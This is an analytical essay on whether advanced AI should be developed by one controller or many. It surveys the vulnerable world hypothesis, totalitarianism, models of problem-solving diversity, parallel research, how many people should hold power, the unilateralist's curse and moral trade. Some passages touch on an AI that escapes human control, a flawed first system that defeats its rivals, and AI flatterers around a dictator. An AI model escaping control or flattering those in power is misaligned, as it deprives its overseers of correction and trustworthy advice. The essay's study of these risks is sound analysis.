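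For the first kind of danger, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI systems would analyse the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's output. Bostrom shares Helbing's worry that people under surveillance might become "more guarded and blandly conventional", and he acknowledges that global governance could reduce useful competition and diversity between states. He doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

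The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay and discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that even a terrible engineered disease would not make mass surveillance necessary, because very good vaccines or protective equipment might stop it. That would be a much better solution than surveillance if it worked, but someone must develop the defence before the attack.

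The danger from having separate actors depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier. If defence is about as easy as attack, many well-behaved AI systems could contain a single dangerous one, just as most societies contain their criminals. If attack is much easier, each additional actor adds to the danger. Even well-meaning actors add to it, because the more of them there are who can act alone, the more likely it is that one will misjudge the risk (the unilateralist's curse).

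### Rivals as a safeguard

A world authority strong enough to prevent these disasters could also cause one. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, predicts that a single government would reduce the danger of nuclear war and deal with pandemics better than separate nations do. But it also classes a stable world tyranny as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's whole future.

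The economist Bryan Caplan examined that risk in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. In extracts published in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes always fade or the world was lucky.

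Caplan thinks that totalitarian regimes depend on finding successors who still believe in the system. A totalitarian state that wants to keep up with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn from them, and what they learn may destroy their faith. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no freer countries. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem. An AI system that never aged or changed its aims would seem to solve it completely.

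Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. He admitted that this involved guesswork. Three regimes are also a small sample, and they ended or softened in different ways. His explanation fits the Soviet Union better than Nazi Germany, whose leaders lost a war before they had to choose a successor. But the war also supports his broader point, since a world government would have no foreign armies to fear.

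The ability to leave is another safeguard that depends on rival governments. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* notes that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". This protection is imperfect today because dictators close borders and other countries turn refugees away. Even so, a government that can lose its best engineers to a neighbour has some reason to treat them well.

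Several AI systems would also give developers more chances to learn. If the first powerful system had a flaw, they could correct it in the next one, and neither would control the world in the meantime. The maker of a singleton might have to get its aims right the first time. That would be hard, because few researchers in 2015 expected advanced AI to look like today's language models, and much of the safety research from that time does not obviously apply to them. Developers made progress largely by trying things on systems too weak to do much harm. They would lose these extra chances if the first flawed system could defeat all the others.

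Weaker actors might prevent such a victory by joining forces against the leader, but they would have to organise at least as fast as the leader improves. A coalition has plenty of time to form if each improvement takes months of training and brings smaller gains than the last. But a lead of a few weeks might be decisive if a system can redesign itself in days and each version is better at designing the next. Strong defences against hacking would also help the coalition by making it harder for the leader to sabotage its rivals. However, these defences would also protect dangerous AI systems, and a peaceful coalition could split into two hostile blocs.

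Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. If he is right, nations may be choosing between an authority they design together and one that the winner of a race imposes on them. He suggests that creating it in advance could divide the benefits more fairly, but warns that trying to create it by force while other powers were still strong could be damaging and risky. The argument for acting early is therefore much stronger if nations can agree, because a nation that tries to impose the authority may start the war that the authority was meant to prevent.

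### A few shared rules

A middle position is for separate actors to agree on a few rules and remain free to differ about everything else. They might ban AI systems that help people make plagues, and require outside tests before anyone trains a system above a certain level of ability. Developers would still choose their own methods, customers and aims. Bostrom's argument about dangerous technologies is compatible with something like this. He asks for the power to stop things that a very large majority strongly opposes and to solve coordination problems that could otherwise devastate civilisation, but that power need not extend to making states cooperate on other issues.

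Governments can agree on a short list of rules more easily than a long one. Suppose ten governments must all accept each rule, and each has a 90% chance of accepting any given one. If their decisions are independent, a single rule has about a 35% chance of passing, and ten rules have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of all passing. Governments can improve these odds by trading concessions, but each trade may add a rule that isn't needed for safety, such as a subsidy or a protected market, which would leave less room for variety.

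Seeking consensus can itself produce conformity. Governments that negotiate for years may come to rely on the same experts and definitions. A delegate who holds out alone risks blame if the talks fail, so some will drop objections they still think are right. The agreed text may then look like the shared judgement of ten governments when only three examined the question closely.

A shared rule can also make everyone vulnerable to the same mistake. Five developers might each have a safety test with a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. If they all adopt one test, there is a 20% chance that nobody finds the flaw. If they design their own tests and the errors are unrelated, there is only about one chance in 3,000 that all five miss it, but a 67% chance that at least one developer misses it and releases a dangerous system. The developers would do better to keep their different tests and agree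 to report what they find, so that they all benefit from whichever test works without having to agree on it in advance.

The number of rules is a poor guide to how much freedom they leave. The High-tech Panopticon could exist to enforce a single ban on weapons of mass destruction, and people would still have to wear cameras all day. If the most capable AI can be built only in enormous data centres, inspectors can enforce a rule about building it by visiting a few sites. If a few home computers become enough, enforcing the same rule might require watching millions of homes. Anyone who wants both shared rules and diversity therefore has to limit how closely enforcers may watch people, and accept that some rules will then be impossible to enforce.

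The parties also have to stop the list of rules from growing. A body that can inspect data centres for dangerous weapons research could also look for banned political opinions. The parties might require a very large majority for any new rule and give most rules an expiry date, so that they lapse if support fades. A ban on engineered plagues should probably not lapse so easily. Bostrom warns that international agreements can take decades, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, but he admits that its mere existence could make oppression more likely.

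## Formal models of diversity in problem solving

People who claim that separate actors find better solutions often rely on mathematical models. Most of these are simulations in which simple programs, called agents, search for the best answer to a problem, alone or in groups. They can help show whether a single central actor would settle for worse solutions, but they have little to do with freedom, war or tyranny.

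### A search around a ring

Hong and Page (2004) built the best-known model, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, to test whether a team picked at random could beat a team of the best individuals. They put 2,000 possible solutions on a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as (1, 4, 11). An agent with these steps first looks one place clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. From its current position, it then looks 4 places ahead, then 11, then 1 again, moving each time it finds a higher value and stopping when none of its steps would reach one. The order of the steps matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents.

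An agent's score is the average value of the points where it stops after starting once from each point on the ring. In a team, when one agent gets stuck, the next continues from the same point, and they keep taking turns until no member can find a better point.

In one run, individual agents scored between 84.3 and 87.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 on their own, and ten random agents averaged 85.6. But as a team, the random ten scored 94.7, while the best ten scored 93.2. The table shows average team scores over 50 runs.

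| Team | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, steps of up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty agents, steps of up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten agents, steps of up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

A team of the best agents does worse than a random team because its members are too alike. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) lists the top nine agents on one such ring, and all nine use steps of both 4 and 12. They tend to get stuck in the same places, so the second agent adds little to the first. A random team has more step lengths to try. The gap narrows with teams of twenty because the top twenty agents differ from one another more than the top ten do.

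The effect is modest. Working as a team added five or six points to the best agents' scores, and choosing the team at random added only about two more.

### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. They assume that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that for any solution other than the best, at least one agent can improve it, and that a single agent has the highest average score. Under these conditions, a large enough team picked at random will beat an equally large team of the top performers from a much larger pool.

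*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets the conditions. It has four solutions and three agents, and the table shows where each agent goes from each solution.

| Start | Value | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

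Agent 1 is the best individual, with an average of 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. But a hundred copies of agent 1 also average 0.75, since they all stop at b if they start at a. Agents 1 and 2 together always reach d, because each can move on from the point where the other gets stuck. Even the two weaker agents, 2 and 3, average 0.81 together, which is more than any number of copies of agent 1. However, only agent 1 can get from c to d, so a diverse team still needs a member that can take the last step.

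The mathematician Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial. She illustrates the proof with six agents and a die. If a random team is picked by rolling the die 50 times, it will almost certainly include all six agents. If the die is then rolled 10,000 times and the 50 best agents are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one. Unsurprisingly, the team with all six agents outperforms the 50 copies. Thompson adds that the theorem doesn't help with hiring, because an employer cannot clone the applicants. She also found that the theorem fails unless every solution has a different value, a condition that Hong and Page had not stated.

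Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, considers Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid. Romaniega agrees with Thompson. By ruling out copies and making other assumptions that he finds more realistic, he proves a similar theorem in which ability beats diversity. Hong and Page say that the top performers are identical because the version they published is simple, and that in a more general version the best agents are only similar.

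The objection about clones is much weaker for AI. A company can run a million copies of its best model and has an obvious reason to. If those copies all get stuck on the same problems, the millionth adds almost nothing, as in Thompson's example. But copies of a language model don't behave identically, because they generate each word partly at random, so they are a little more useful together than copies of agent 1.

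A more serious limitation is that all the agents rank the solutions in the same order. If agent 1 preferred c to b and agent 2 preferred b to c, they would pass the problem back and forth forever, and there would be no agreed score for judging the team. Hong and Page's result therefore supports using different methods to pursue a shared aim, but not Helbing's argument that different groups should pursue different aims. The model also requires agents to recognise a better solution when they reach it, which people often cannot do when judging a new policy or an AI system's safety.

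### Randomness, diversity and expertise

Thompson suggested another explanation for the simulation, which is that the random team may have won because it was random. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve a search. To test her explanation, she built teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

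Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original interpretation and argues that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page compare two agents' steps position by position, so they count (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different even though both agents use the same three steps. A team could therefore get a high diversity score while trying only a few step lengths. Grim and colleagues, who include Singer, instead built teams to cover as many step lengths as possible, with no random selection. These teams did significantly better than random ones, which is strong evidence against Thompson's explanation, at least for this model. The result also suggests that five AI laboratories whose methods have different names are usefully diverse only if some of them can make progress where the others are stuck.

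Grim and colleagues also found that a team of the best individual agents can beat a random team. They first repeated Hong and Page's simulation with teams of nine on 1,000 rings, and the random team won on 97.6% of them. In that simulation, each value on the ring is independent of its neighbours, so an agent at a good solution can infer nothing about the solution next to it. Many real problems are smoother. For example, an engineer who slightly changes a good engine usually gets another fairly good engine. To imitate this, Grim and colleagues set random values only at some points on the ring and joined them with straight lines. Once those points were more than about four places apart on average, the team of the best individuals did better, but only slightly. At an average distance of six, it scored 0.760 and random teams scored 0.756, out of a maximum of 1.

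Smoothness also affects whether the best agents are skilled or just lucky. On a fully random ring, an agent's high score doesn't predict how it will do on the next ring, so the top agents are just lucky. On smoother rings, the same agents do well consistently. Nearly all of them have a step of 1, which lets them climb gradually, and on the smoother of these rings nearly all also have a step of 12, which lets them jump across a dip. Grim and colleagues reserve the word "expert" for agents whose skill carries over from ring to ring. Hong and Page's simulation uses fully random rings, so it contains no experts in this sense and cannot show that diverse groups beat them.

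Diversity regained its advantage when the agents had more methods to choose from. As a rule of thumb, random teams did better when the longest available step was at least three times the average distance. At an average distance of eight, for example, they won again once steps could be as long as 24. If superintelligence greatly increased the number of ways to approach a problem, this would favour diverse teams, but only on problems that were rough enough.

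Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, consider models of this kind inadequate for weighing diversity against ability. One reason to agree is that the agents have so little ability. Thompson points out that the best method on the ring is to check all 2,000 points, which would leave a team nothing to add, but Hong and Page exclude any agent that always succeeds.

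A superintelligence might be that good at many tasks, but probably not at all of them. If a design involved 60 yes-or-no choices, a system that tested a billion combinations per second would need about 37 years to try them all. With 100 choices, it would need about 40 trillion years. It would have to use shortcuts, and any shortcut can miss the best design. Diversity could therefore still help a superintelligence, but on harder problems than the ones where it helps people.

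### How much ability diversity is worth

Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, measures the value of diversity in a different setting, where a group votes on which of several options is correct. Each voter either decides independently or, with probability π, copies an opinion leader, so a lower π means a more diverse group. The voters' competence, Δp, is the probability that a voter who decides independently approves the correct option minus the probability that they approve a wrong one.

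Now compare two groups that start out the same. In one, π falls by ε, and in the other, Δp rises by λ. On Karge's calculation, the more diverse group does better if

ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δp).

A small increase in voters' independence can help as much as a larger increase in their competence. For example, if voters copy the leader 20% of the time and have a margin of 40 percentage points, reducing the copying to 14% would help about as much as raising the margin to 50 points.

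This comparison concerns the worst case, in which the leader backs only wrong options. It is a poor guide when the leader is nearly always right, as a superintelligence might be.

### When scientists share too much

Even a group with many methods may drop the best one too early. Zollman (2007) studied this danger in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* by simulating scientists who learn from their own experiments and those of their contacts.

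Suppose doctors can use an old treatment that cures 50% of patients or a new one that cures 55%, but they don't know the new one's cure rate. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better so far. There is about a 13% chance that the new treatment will cure fewer than half of its first 100 patients. If all the doctors hear about those patients, they may all return to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the results that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, some will probably still be using the new treatment when its results improve.

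Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, but it also takes longer to agree.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes how doctors disagreed for decades about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them almost stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in the 1980s they produced decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible.

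Scientists can also preserve variety by being stubborn. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), a simulated community keeps exploring if either information is limited or its members start with extreme beliefs. If both are true, the members never agree, even after the evidence should have settled the matter. This is a risk of having diversified actors, since rival AI developers who kept their results secret and were each devoted to their own method might go on using bad methods indefinitely. Variety benefits the community only if it is transient, meaning that the community eventually adopts the better answer.

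David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a similar conclusion in 2007 with another kind of problem. In their simulation, a solution is a string of yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on several others, so agents can easily get stuck. Each agent copies a contact whose solution is better than its own, or tries a small change if no contact has a better one. When every agent was in contact with every other, good solutions spread quickly and the group did better at first, but soon all the agents had the same solution and little left to explore. Agents in a slower network, where each had only a few contacts, did better in the end. The fast network might still be preferable when time is short.

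Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that agents with different abilities did best when they were mixed. Those with different knowledge did better in the long run when they worked beside others who knew similar things, because this preserved variety across the population. By that reasoning, several laboratories could each be quite uniform internally and still form a diverse field.

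Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More*, 2017) reran Zollman's model with many different settings and found that limited sharing helps only in a narrow range of them. It helps when learning is hard because there are few scientists, their experiments are small, or the options are almost equally good. In the doctors example, if the first reports covered 1,000 patients instead of 100, the new treatment would look worse than the old one less than once in 1,000 times. Sharing everything would then carry little risk and would be faster. Scientists seldom know in advance whether their problem is hard enough for limited sharing to help. In a later survey, Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no simple relationship between the structure of a network and what its members come to believe.

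The models also concern who talks to whom, which is separate from who is in charge. A single authority could forbid its teams to exchange results for two years, while independent companies might learn of one another's discoveries within weeks as staff change jobs and engineers study rival products. Information would then spread more slowly under the single authority, which might reach a better answer on a hard problem as a result. Researchers have since tested some of these predictions in experiments with people.

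### Five projects and one owner

The economist Richard Nelson made a classic case for parallel research in 1961. If nobody knows which approach will work, it can pay to start several, learn from the early stages and drop the ones that disappoint. Suppose there are five approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67%.

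If all five rely on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, the probability is only 20%, and funding more than one of them is a waste of money.

This formula does not include the number of owners. One government could fund all five projects and have the same 67% chance as five companies, and the Manhattan Project did pursue several methods of making bomb material at once. A single owner could also put all its money into one project if that had better odds. If five companies had to divide the world's supply of chips, and this reduced each one's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41%. Concentration would then be better if a single project with all the chips had a 50% chance.

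Competition may even make projects more alike. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in 1987 that competing firms can choose research projects that are too similar from society's point of view. In an invented example, two firms compete for a prize worth 100, which they share equally if both succeed. Approach X has a 50% chance of working, and if it works, it works for everyone who tries it. Approach Y has a 30% chance of working, independent of X.

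If both firms choose X, each can expect 25. A firm that switched to Y while its rival stayed with X would expect only 22.5, so neither switches. The chance that at least one firm succeeds is then 50%, compared with 65% if one of them had chosen Y. The firm on Y would expect to earn less for working on the less promising approach, while much of the benefit would go to the public. A single owner of both firms would collect the whole prize whichever approach worked, so it would put one firm on each approach.

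The result depends on the odds. If Y had a 40% chance of success, a firm that switched would expect 30, and the two firms would pursue different approaches without being told to. The example also assumes that a second success is worthless to society. Two working systems could be worth more than one if customers gained from lower prices, or if each system could help find the other's faults.

If a single owner has one committee choose all five projects, they may share the committee's mistakes, which the formula does not account for. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the committee holds a false belief that would ruin everything it funds. For each project to keep an overall 20% chance of success, it must have a 28.6% chance when the committee is right. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 57%, instead of 67%. The owner could reduce this loss by appointing five committees with different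 views, provided it did not choose all the members for agreeing with it. Five companies would suffer the same loss if they all depended on investors who held the same false belief.

### Teams of AI agents

Singer and Garzino Demo use many of these findings to argue that AI developers are wrong to aim for a single supremely able model, and that deep discoveries are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents. Such teams would consider more hypotheses and pursue unpopular ones for longer. Some members could be cautious while others took risks, and it is hard for one researcher to do both. AI teams would avoid much of the friction that makes diverse human teams difficult to run, and could explore many approaches at once for little more than the cost of computing.

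Their argument relies partly on Hong and Page, whom they credit with proving that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems. That claim is too strong, given Singer's own findings with Grim and colleagues on smoother problems. Problems of discovery may often be rough enough for diverse groups to do better, but one would have to show this for each kind of problem.

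The simplest way to get diversity from a single model, according to Singer and Garzino Demo, is to run copies of it with more randomness in their choice of words. Developers can also instruct one copy to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. Singer and Garzino Demo regard both methods as useful, but a model that criticises its own work will usually still have the gaps in knowledge that caused its errors. They object to "mixture of experts" models for a similar reason. The components that handle different parts of a task learn together from the same data and have the same blind spots. The deepest diversity comes from models with different training data or designs.

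One company could train several unlike models and have them debate, check one another's work and compete for computing time. Singer and Garzino Demo describe artificial "ecosystems" in which groups of agents publish results, review them without seeing how the others worked, and apply to artificial funding agencies. Nothing in that description requires a second owner, so their argument for many agents does not, as it stands, support having many controllers.

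Having many controllers would not be enough to produce the diversity the paper calls for either. The paper describes today's competing developers as all trying to build the next individual model to top the rankings, because that brings investment, staff and customers. It also mentions the 2008 financial crisis, which nearly every major economic model failed to predict because economists at many different institutions shared the same assumptions about markets.

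The argument comes closest to supporting separate controllers when Singer and Garzino Demo discuss management. They warn that a cautious manager in a hierarchy might suppress a wild idea before anyone could develop it, so they prefer groups that work in isolation and can fail without causing the others to fail. A body with sole control of superintelligence could suppress ideas in the same way at any time. Even if it promised each team ten years of funding, it could break that promise, and the team would have no other funder.

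If there are separate controllers, an outsider can pursue an idea that one of them rejects, but only if the outsider can afford the work. Singer and Garzino Demo cite as a successful long shot the Wright brothers, who built an aeroplane when most experts expected such attempts to fail. The brothers paid for their experiments with profits from their bicycle business, so they did not have to convince anyone first. Training a leading AI model costs far too much to fund that way, so a team with an unpopular idea would have to find an investor who did not share the general opinion.

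## Models of how many people should hold power

A society could be very good at solving problems and still pursue bad aims. Some researchers have therefore modelled how many "powerholders", or people whose values significantly influence the long-term future, there should be.

The number of powerholders can differ from the number of controllers. A single world project that set its aims by a vote of a billion people would have one controller and a billion powerholders. Five companies whose founders ignored everyone else would have five controllers and five powerholders.

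*The value of moral diversity* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that 10,000 to a million powerholders would be best, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate comes from several simple models, and most of the numbers in them are guesses.

### One committed person among thousands

The essay describes four kinds of powerholder:

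- bodhisattvas, who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with varied, flourishing beings, and whose values count as correct in the model;
- rivals, who want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves;
- easygoers, who would be satisfied with a pleasant civilisation in our own galaxy and care little about the rest;
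- destroyers, who would ruin nearly everything if they could.

Suppose first that there are no destroyers and that an auction distributes the galaxies. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, so distant ones stay cheap and go to bodhisattvas and rivals. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the future reaches B/(B + R) of its possible value. A single bodhisattva with no rivals could therefore secure almost all of that value, even among thousands of easygoers.

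A formula for the expected value follows from these assumptions, though the essay does not state it in this form. If each of N powerholders has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival, the expected value is

p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)<sup>N</sup>).

The first part is the share that bodhisattvas can expect if there is at least one bodhisattva or rival, and the second is the chance of having at least one. The table uses the essay's example of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, and its last column adds one destroyer per 100,000. A value of 1 is the best possible future.

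| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

Without destroyers, going from 10,000 powerholders to a million raises the average outcome only a little but makes the outcome much less variable. With 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none is a bodhisattva, in which case the future is worth nothing by this measure. With a million, there are about 100 bodhisattvas and 100 rivals, and the result is almost always close to half.

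Destroyers reverse this because a single one reduces the value to zero. A group of a million people would include about ten destroyers, and the chance that it would include none is about 1 in 22,000. In this example, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000.

Forethought makes a "wild guess" that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, and finds that adding powerholders improves outcomes until there are about 10,000. At the lowest rate, having a million powerholders would reduce expected value by only about 1%. Forethought also thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage. A destroyer might trigger a physical process that destroyed everything it reached, but the other powerholders would probably see the danger and demand guarantees before letting anyone leave the solar system.

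The danger also depends on what kind of power people hold. Someone with one vote in a million cannot destroy anything alone, but someone with a private fleet of spacecraft might. The risk of destroyers is therefore a reason to avoid giving a million people separate control of dangerous technology, but not a reason to ignore their values.

### Goods that everyone values a little

If a tenth of all powerholders were rivals, a few bodhisattvas would achieve very little. The essay has another argument for this case. Suppose everyone would most like to fill their share of the universe with copies of themselves, but also places a small value on happy civilisations, whoever creates them. Such civilisations would be a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons.

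If people value the shared good m times as much as their private one, they all gain by switching to the shared good together once there are more than 1/m of them. If m is one thousandth, a thousand people would break even, and a million would each get a thousand times as much value as before. Forethought guesses that m lies between one millionth and 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, the chance that everyone would gain by switching is about 17% with ten powerholders, 50% with a thousand, and 100% with a million.

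Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion, in which each person cares five billion times as much about private projects as about the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs and comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
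| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Spreading power does not promote the shared good here unless people can also act together, which is difficult because each person would prefer that the others contribute. A contract that needs everyone's signature fails if one person refuses. If only 90% of people need to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't. Advanced technology might even let people alter their own minds to stop caring about the good and so avoid contributing.

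The paper therefore recommends spreading power widely under a government that can collect taxes, and warns against having millions of independent states. This supports having many powerholders but few governments, which poses a difficulty for critics of central control who expect separate actors to need only a few rules.

The argument also depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If they kept doing this, neither coordination nor a wider spread of power would change how much they gave. If people's private wants are easy to satisfy, a dictator might spend more on the shared good. Suppose 100 people have 150 units of resources, and each wants one unit for themselves before anything else. They would have 50 units left for the shared good, while a dictator who controlled all 150 would have 149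 left.

The most widely shared good is not certain to win either. Someone who values their nation's benefit 100 times as much as the world's would rather join a billion compatriots than 10 billion people from all nations. People might also agree on something worthless or cruel, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

A more speculative idea, "evidential cooperation in large worlds", would weaken the case for spreading power. Under this idea, people treat their own choices as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. A dictator who reasoned this way might fund the shared good because doing so would be evidence that countless distant others were funding it too. The number of powerholders on Earth would then matter much less, but only if the dictator accepted a disputed theory of decision-making.

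### Arguing with equals

Powerholders might also improve one another's values. A lone dictator could end up surrounded by human and AI flatterers who never seriously challenged them. Forethought expects 10 to 100 powerholders with different outlooks to provide most of the benefit of honest disagreement, as long as they talk to one another.

Having more powerholders could help because one of them might hold a rare outlook containing an insight that others would accept if they understood it. That person could have superintelligent systems work out the outlook's strongest version. But a single very open-minded person could do the same for every known outlook and have the systems invent millions more. The essay's guess is that between one in ten and one in 10,000 people would do this, so it suggests there is little benefit in having more than 10,000 powerholders.

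People without power can also argue for unusual values, but the essay argues that they might lack access to superintelligence, depend on the goodwill of those in charge, or be ignored. A single authority could fix the lack of access by giving dissidents their own computing power, but it could not easily ensure that it would listen to them.

The overall range of 10,000 to a million comes from setting these limits side by side; no single calculation weighs them against one another. The essay's author suspects the best number is higher, because the models leave out fairness, the illegitimacy of coups, and the tendency of power grabs to put bad people in charge.

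Forethought concludes that preventing small groups from seizing power with AI is more important than preventing gentler forms of concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. This follows from uncertainty about the rates, because if bodhisattvas might be common, even ten rulers could be much better than one. It doesn't follow from the worked example, where 100 rulers are almost as bad as one.

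### Well-meaning people who act alone

Having many actors can lead to disaster even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead. The country that acts is the one with the highest estimate of the benefits, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

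If each of N actors has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

If five actors each independently have a 10% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is about 41%. For twenty actors, it is about 88%. Vetoes have the same problem in reverse, because a single mistaken government can block a good proposal. An international project that gave every member a veto would be protected against rash decisions but might miss many good ones.

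Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. These people can share evidence and talk first, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where the typical error in judging the benefit is 1, two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four should each wait for one above 1. People can also follow the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" by deferring to a law, a vote or a chosen decision-maker while continuing to disagree. The principle therefore does not require conformity of opinion.

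In the example with five actors, voting does much better than leaving the decision to one person. A majority would choose the harmful action only if at least three actors made the same mistake, and the chance of that is 0.9%. If one of the five had sole authority, the chance of the harmful action would be 10%.

If all five relied on the same AI adviser, which was wrong 10% of the time, a vote would be no more reliable than the adviser. But the chance that at least one of them took the harmful action alone would fall from 41% to 10%. Correlated errors would therefore make separate action safer and group decisions more dangerous.

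Bostrom and colleagues admit that following the principle of conformity might have made history worse. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. But successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. It is also possible that people in the past were so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was good for them.

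*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressure to conform is still strong. Its examples of people who were right to act alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. A commenter on the essay points out that the model assumes a shared idea of the common good. If people want different things, a majority vote may prevent mistakes but may also impose the majority's values on everyone else.

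Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that existing institutions often deal with the curse already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of possible side effects, because later tests are designed to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. If a superintelligence could escape human control, there might be no later test to catch a mistake.

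### Bargains between different values

People with different values can also make deals. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines a moral trade as an exchange that both parties think makes the world better or helps them meet their moral obligations. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals, and Paul, who cares more about poverty. If Greg donates to the poor and Paul stops eating meat, each thinks the world has improved.

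Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that trade of this kind is the most likely route to a very good future. For example, one group might want a pleasant version of ordinary life, and another might want as much happiness in the universe as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took every other galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligence could help find such deals and make unbreakable contracts.

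MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering these arguments, he puts it at 5% to 10%.

Trade works badly when several parties each want as much as possible of the same resources. Sometimes they can create something that suits them all, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. But two people who worship different gods may have no such compromise, although either could make a deal with an environmentalist. Having many factions is therefore less useful than having factions that want different kinds of things.

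Threats could be worse than having no trade at all. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she could threaten to mistreat thousands of them unless he gives her his resources. Even a few threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. If 1% of all resources went into harms that were 100 times as bad, per unit of resources, as the other 99% was good, the harms would cancel all the good. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats closely and are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

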